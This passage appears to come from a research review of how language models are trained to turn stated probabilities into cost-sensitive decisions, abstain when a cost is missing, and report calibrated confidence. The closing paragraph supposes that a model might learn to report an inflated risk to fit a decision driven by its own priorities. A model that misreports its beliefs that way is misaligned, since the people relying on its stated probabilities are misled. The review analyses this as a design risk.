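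### What the models learn from

Yamin and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts a model to reproduce example replies. Each example reply contains the model's own p_E from before training and the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. For the student, the target is 0.70 and "intervene" when a false positive costs 100 and a false negative costs 1,000, because the expected cost is 30 for supporting the student and 700 for holding back. When the false positive is ten times as costly as the false negative, the target probability is still 0.70, but the action is "hold".

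They trained two versions of each model. In *direct* training, the target contains only the probability and the action. In *reasoning* training, the target begins with the model's own earlier explanation that ended with the probability closest to p_E. A calculation follows, which a program fills in from the payoffs.

The training targets don't depend on what happened to the student. If the student graduated, training on that outcome would teach the model to lower its estimate and not intervene. That might improve its forecasts, but intervening at an estimate of 0.70 was the right decision given the information available at the time. Training on outcomes would also make it impossible to tell whether the model decided better because it had learned to weigh costs or because it had learned more about students.

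*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to avoid training on outcomes alone. It compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences the model has to infer. The first was trained on the user's true choices, and the second on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. The second version matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first.

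Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and used those beliefs to calculate the best flight. This raised the match by 9 percentage points for the model trained on true choices but only 2 for the other. The model trained on true choices evidently held information it didn't use. However, the assistant's recommendations reflect correct beliefs, whereas Yamin and colleagues use whatever the model already believes.

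### Coherent and wrong

A model's beliefs can be badly mistaken. Suppose the student's true risk is 0.70 but the model's estimate is 0.05. If acting needlessly costs 100 and wrongly holding back costs 1,000, the threshold for acting is 0.091, so the training target is to hold back. A model that learns this perfectly scores zero on both measures. Its expected loss is 50 under its own estimate but 700 under the true risk. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy.

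Training could even make a decision worse. Before training, the model might have intervened despite reporting 0.05, perhaps because its decision reflected something that its probability left out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the avoidable loss in a way that reveals such cases. If L is the expected loss at the true probability,

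avoidable loss = [L(implied action) − L(best action)] + [L(chosen action) − L(implied action)]

where the implied action is the best one at the reported probability. For the untrained model that intervenes, the two brackets are 670 and −670, so its avoidable loss is zero. For the trained model that holds back, they are 670 and 0. Sun and colleagues found a small negative second bracket for Gemini 3.5 Flash on their hardest problems, so its decisions were slightly better there than its reported probabilities implied.

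Coherence is also a poor target by itself because uninformative probabilities can be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising a model by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from its conflicting probabilities. If a model gives 0.70 to an event and 0.40 to its opposite, a bettor who sells the model half a unit of each bet at those prices collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whatever happens. The penalty is therefore 0.05, and it can be calculated without knowing the outcome. But a model that answered 0.50 to every question and its opposite would have no penalty, and Andrews stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

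Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models against a bettor of this kind. The bettor's guaranteed profit from betting on a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. The targets used by Yamin and colleagues offer some protection against such a collapse because they tie each probability to the model's earlier estimate, which preserves the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

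### Results when the prompt gives both costs

Before training, between a quarter and a half of each model's direct decisions contradicted the probability it had stated in the same reply. The larger models did hardly any better. These small models wrote the probability just before choosing, so the contradictions came from failing to apply the costs to it, not from unstable estimates.

Direct training reduced the error for every model in every group of test prompts. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, Yamin and colleagues kept five subjects out of training, including wildfires, heart disease and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. For five of the six models, the error on these subjects was within 3 percentage points of the error on the subjects used in training. The sixth model had a lower error on the new subjects.

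Trained models made more errors on new payoff structures. Yamin and colleagues repeated the training eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In half of the runs, the omitted framings came from different classes, so the model had still trained on another framing from each class, such as insurance when it was tested on intervention. In the other half, the omitted framings made up a whole class. Errors rose more in these runs, where directly trained models were still inconsistent in 16% to 43% of decisions.

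Reasoning training gave the lowest errors overall. On familiar framings, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made errors less than 2% of the time. But these three models needed the training least, since asking them to reason had already reduced their errors to between 5% and 8%. When a class of framings was new, the trained versions of Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than the untrained versions given the same request to reason. The program-written calculations may be responsible, because a model that has learned a fixed calculation for each familiar story could apply the wrong one to a new story, whereas an untrained model has to work out what the payoffs mean.

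The models' probabilities also became more stable. Under direct prompts, the excess distortion fell from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. The pattern of transfer was reversed here, as new framings added at most 0.02 while new subjects doubled or tripled the distortion. This may be because training on a subject also teaches the model which probabilities to report for it. An organisation that retrains a model for student support should check its probabilities again before using it for heart disease, even if it still weighs the consequences correctly.

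### When a cost is missing

Yamin and colleagues then withheld one or both costs. In the student's case, they replaced the sentence about the cost of unnecessary support with one of similar length: "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model has to report a probability and choose a label: false-positive cost missing, false-negative cost missing, both missing, or information complete. It should make a decision only if the information is complete.

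The untrained models scored the 11% to 43% mentioned earlier on this test, with direct prompts. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models rarely notice a missing cost, but the scores suggest a broader problem. A model that always chose "complete" would have scored 50%, because half of the cases were complete. The untrained models must also have mislabelled many complete cases or failed to give a usable answer.

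The rule that a model should make no decision without both costs is also stricter than common sense. At a risk of 0.70, the break-even cost of unnecessary support is about 2,333, so a university adviser who heard that the support takes 45 minutes would reasonably go ahead. The rule makes the model's answers easy to score and stops the model from applying its own priorities without saying so, but a practical assistant might do better to state the break-even cost.

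Direct training raised the share of correct labels to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to between 93% and 99.7% for the others. Reasoning training was never better at this and often worse. But learning to spot missing costs hurt performance on complete cases, where the directly trained models contradicted their own probabilities 12% to 27% of the time. Most of them did worse on these cases than their untrained versions did when asked to reason.

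Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. A directly trained *gate* reads the case first. If it finds a cost missing, it reports its probability, names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to a *specialist*, which received reasoning training only on complete cases. The specialist makes its own estimate and decision without receiving the gate's output.

| | Untrained, direct | Direct training | Reasoning training | Gate and specialist |
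|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 11–43% | 85–99.7% | 59–93% | 85–99.7% |
| Decision contradicts the probability, complete cases | above direct training for every model | 12–27% | 9–50% | 2–18% |
| Right label and, if complete, right decision | at most 30% | 78–94% | below direct training for every model | 88–99% for five of six models |

Five of the six models did best with the combined system. For the smallest Gemma model, the combined system came within two percentage points of direct training alone. Since both systems use the same gate, the gain comes from the specialist's decisions.

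Part of that gain may depend on how the prompts are worded. The gate's prompt states how much worse off each mistake would leave the decision-maker, while the specialist receives the same case in the format it was trained on. A researcher can produce both versions because a program writes the prompts. A hospital that receives one description from a doctor would need a person or another model to rewrite it, which could introduce errors.

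A single model can also separate the two jobs by doing them in order. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that leave out a necessary fact. Even after ordinary training to abstain, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters detected that information was missing in 77.8% of these questions but abstained on only 63.6%. Gu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. These models abstained nearly every time they detected a problem.

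Asking for the label first probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, since the reasoning prompts that Yamin and colleagues used did so too. Gu and colleagues worked with larger models and directly rewarded them for acting on their initial judgement.

### Rewarding probabilities, decisions or their agreement

All the models that Yamin and colleagues trained write a probability before they decide, so the results don't show how such a model behaves when someone asks only for a decision, as most users do. Work by Sun and colleagues suggests that this could matter a great deal.

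They trained Qwen3-8B by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries different replies and learns from a reward for each. Their tasks have known true probabilities, so they could reward accurate probabilities, good decisions, or both in separate exercises. A fourth scheme rewarded an accurate probability and then, later in the same conversation, a decision that followed from it. They tested every version with the probability and decision questions in separate conversations and in the same one. The table shows the change in avoidable loss after training, in percentage points of the largest possible loss, so more negative numbers are better.

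| What the reward favours | Hail warnings, separate | Hail warnings, together | Clinical notes, separate | Clinical notes, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −2.4 | −11.1 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| Good decisions | −18.4 | −3.2 | −18.0 | −7.3 |
| Both, in separate exercises | −15.9 | −12.3 | −15.3 | −8.9 |
| Probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.8 | −12.2 | −4.2 | −11.4 |

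Rewarding the model for decisions that fit its stated probability worked well when that probability was in its context, but most of the benefit disappeared when it wasn't. For hail warnings, when the probability and the decision came from separate conversations, the share of decisions that agreed with the stated probability fell by 33 percentage points. The model's stated forecasts had become much better, but its decisions didn't use them. Training a model to be consistent within one reply therefore doesn't guarantee that separate replies will reflect the same belief.

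Rewarding decisions alone, by contrast, improved hail decisions asked for separately more than any other scheme did, but their agreement with the reported probabilities fell by 12 points because the probabilities hardly improved. A user who only wants good warnings might accept this. Training on probabilities and decisions in separate exercises reduced the loss substantially in every column, and would better suit someone who needs to check the model's reasons or apply a new cost ratio outside the model.

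### Training on stated thresholds

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to follow the kind of threshold that had little effect on Moon's small models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a target t in the prompt and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. These are Wang and colleagues' payoffs, with the penalty set so that t is the threshold for answering. An earlier model trained with these rewards behaved the same way at every target.

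He and colleagues traced the failure to the way the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half of the replies are right and half wrong. At a target of 0.50 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.90 they are 1 and −9. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, the rewards would be 1 and −1 at 0.50 but 5 and −5 at 0.90.

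With this correction and some rescaling to keep high targets from dominating the training, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. This response is much stronger than before, but the accuracy is still short of the 90% that the highest target requires.

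Training decisions at every threshold is closely related to training honest probabilities. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, which doesn't change the best decision. Suppose a program answers whenever the model's stated confidence c is at least t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the score is c − c²/2 if the answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

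qc − c²/2

which is highest when c equals q. The average is therefore a proper scoring rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this connection to train a model's stated confidence and leaves the comparison with the threshold to a program.

### Changing the report instead of the decision

When a model's stated probability and decision conflict, training can change either one. Yamin and colleagues change the decision. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-CTRL* that a model can also learn to change what it reports about itself. They taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, the model saw only flips, never the bias, and it described these coins poorly even though it could imitate them.

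Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model for stating biases that made its own flips likely, but held back ten coins from this stage. For those ten, the model's stated biases explained 24% of the variation in its actual flips before this stage (R² = 0.24) and 64% afterward (R² = 0.64). This was about as high as when the researchers told another model the true biases of the other coins.

The same approach might suit the diagnosis tasks, where the models' decisions contained information about patients that their stated probabilities left out. Training the probabilities to account for the decisions could add that information to them, whereas training the decisions to follow the probabilities would discard it. But a decision also reflects the model's priorities. A model that refers a patient because it puts a high priority on avoiding missed emergencies might learn to report a high risk instead,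 unless the training varies the stated seriousness of each error and requires the probability to stay the same.
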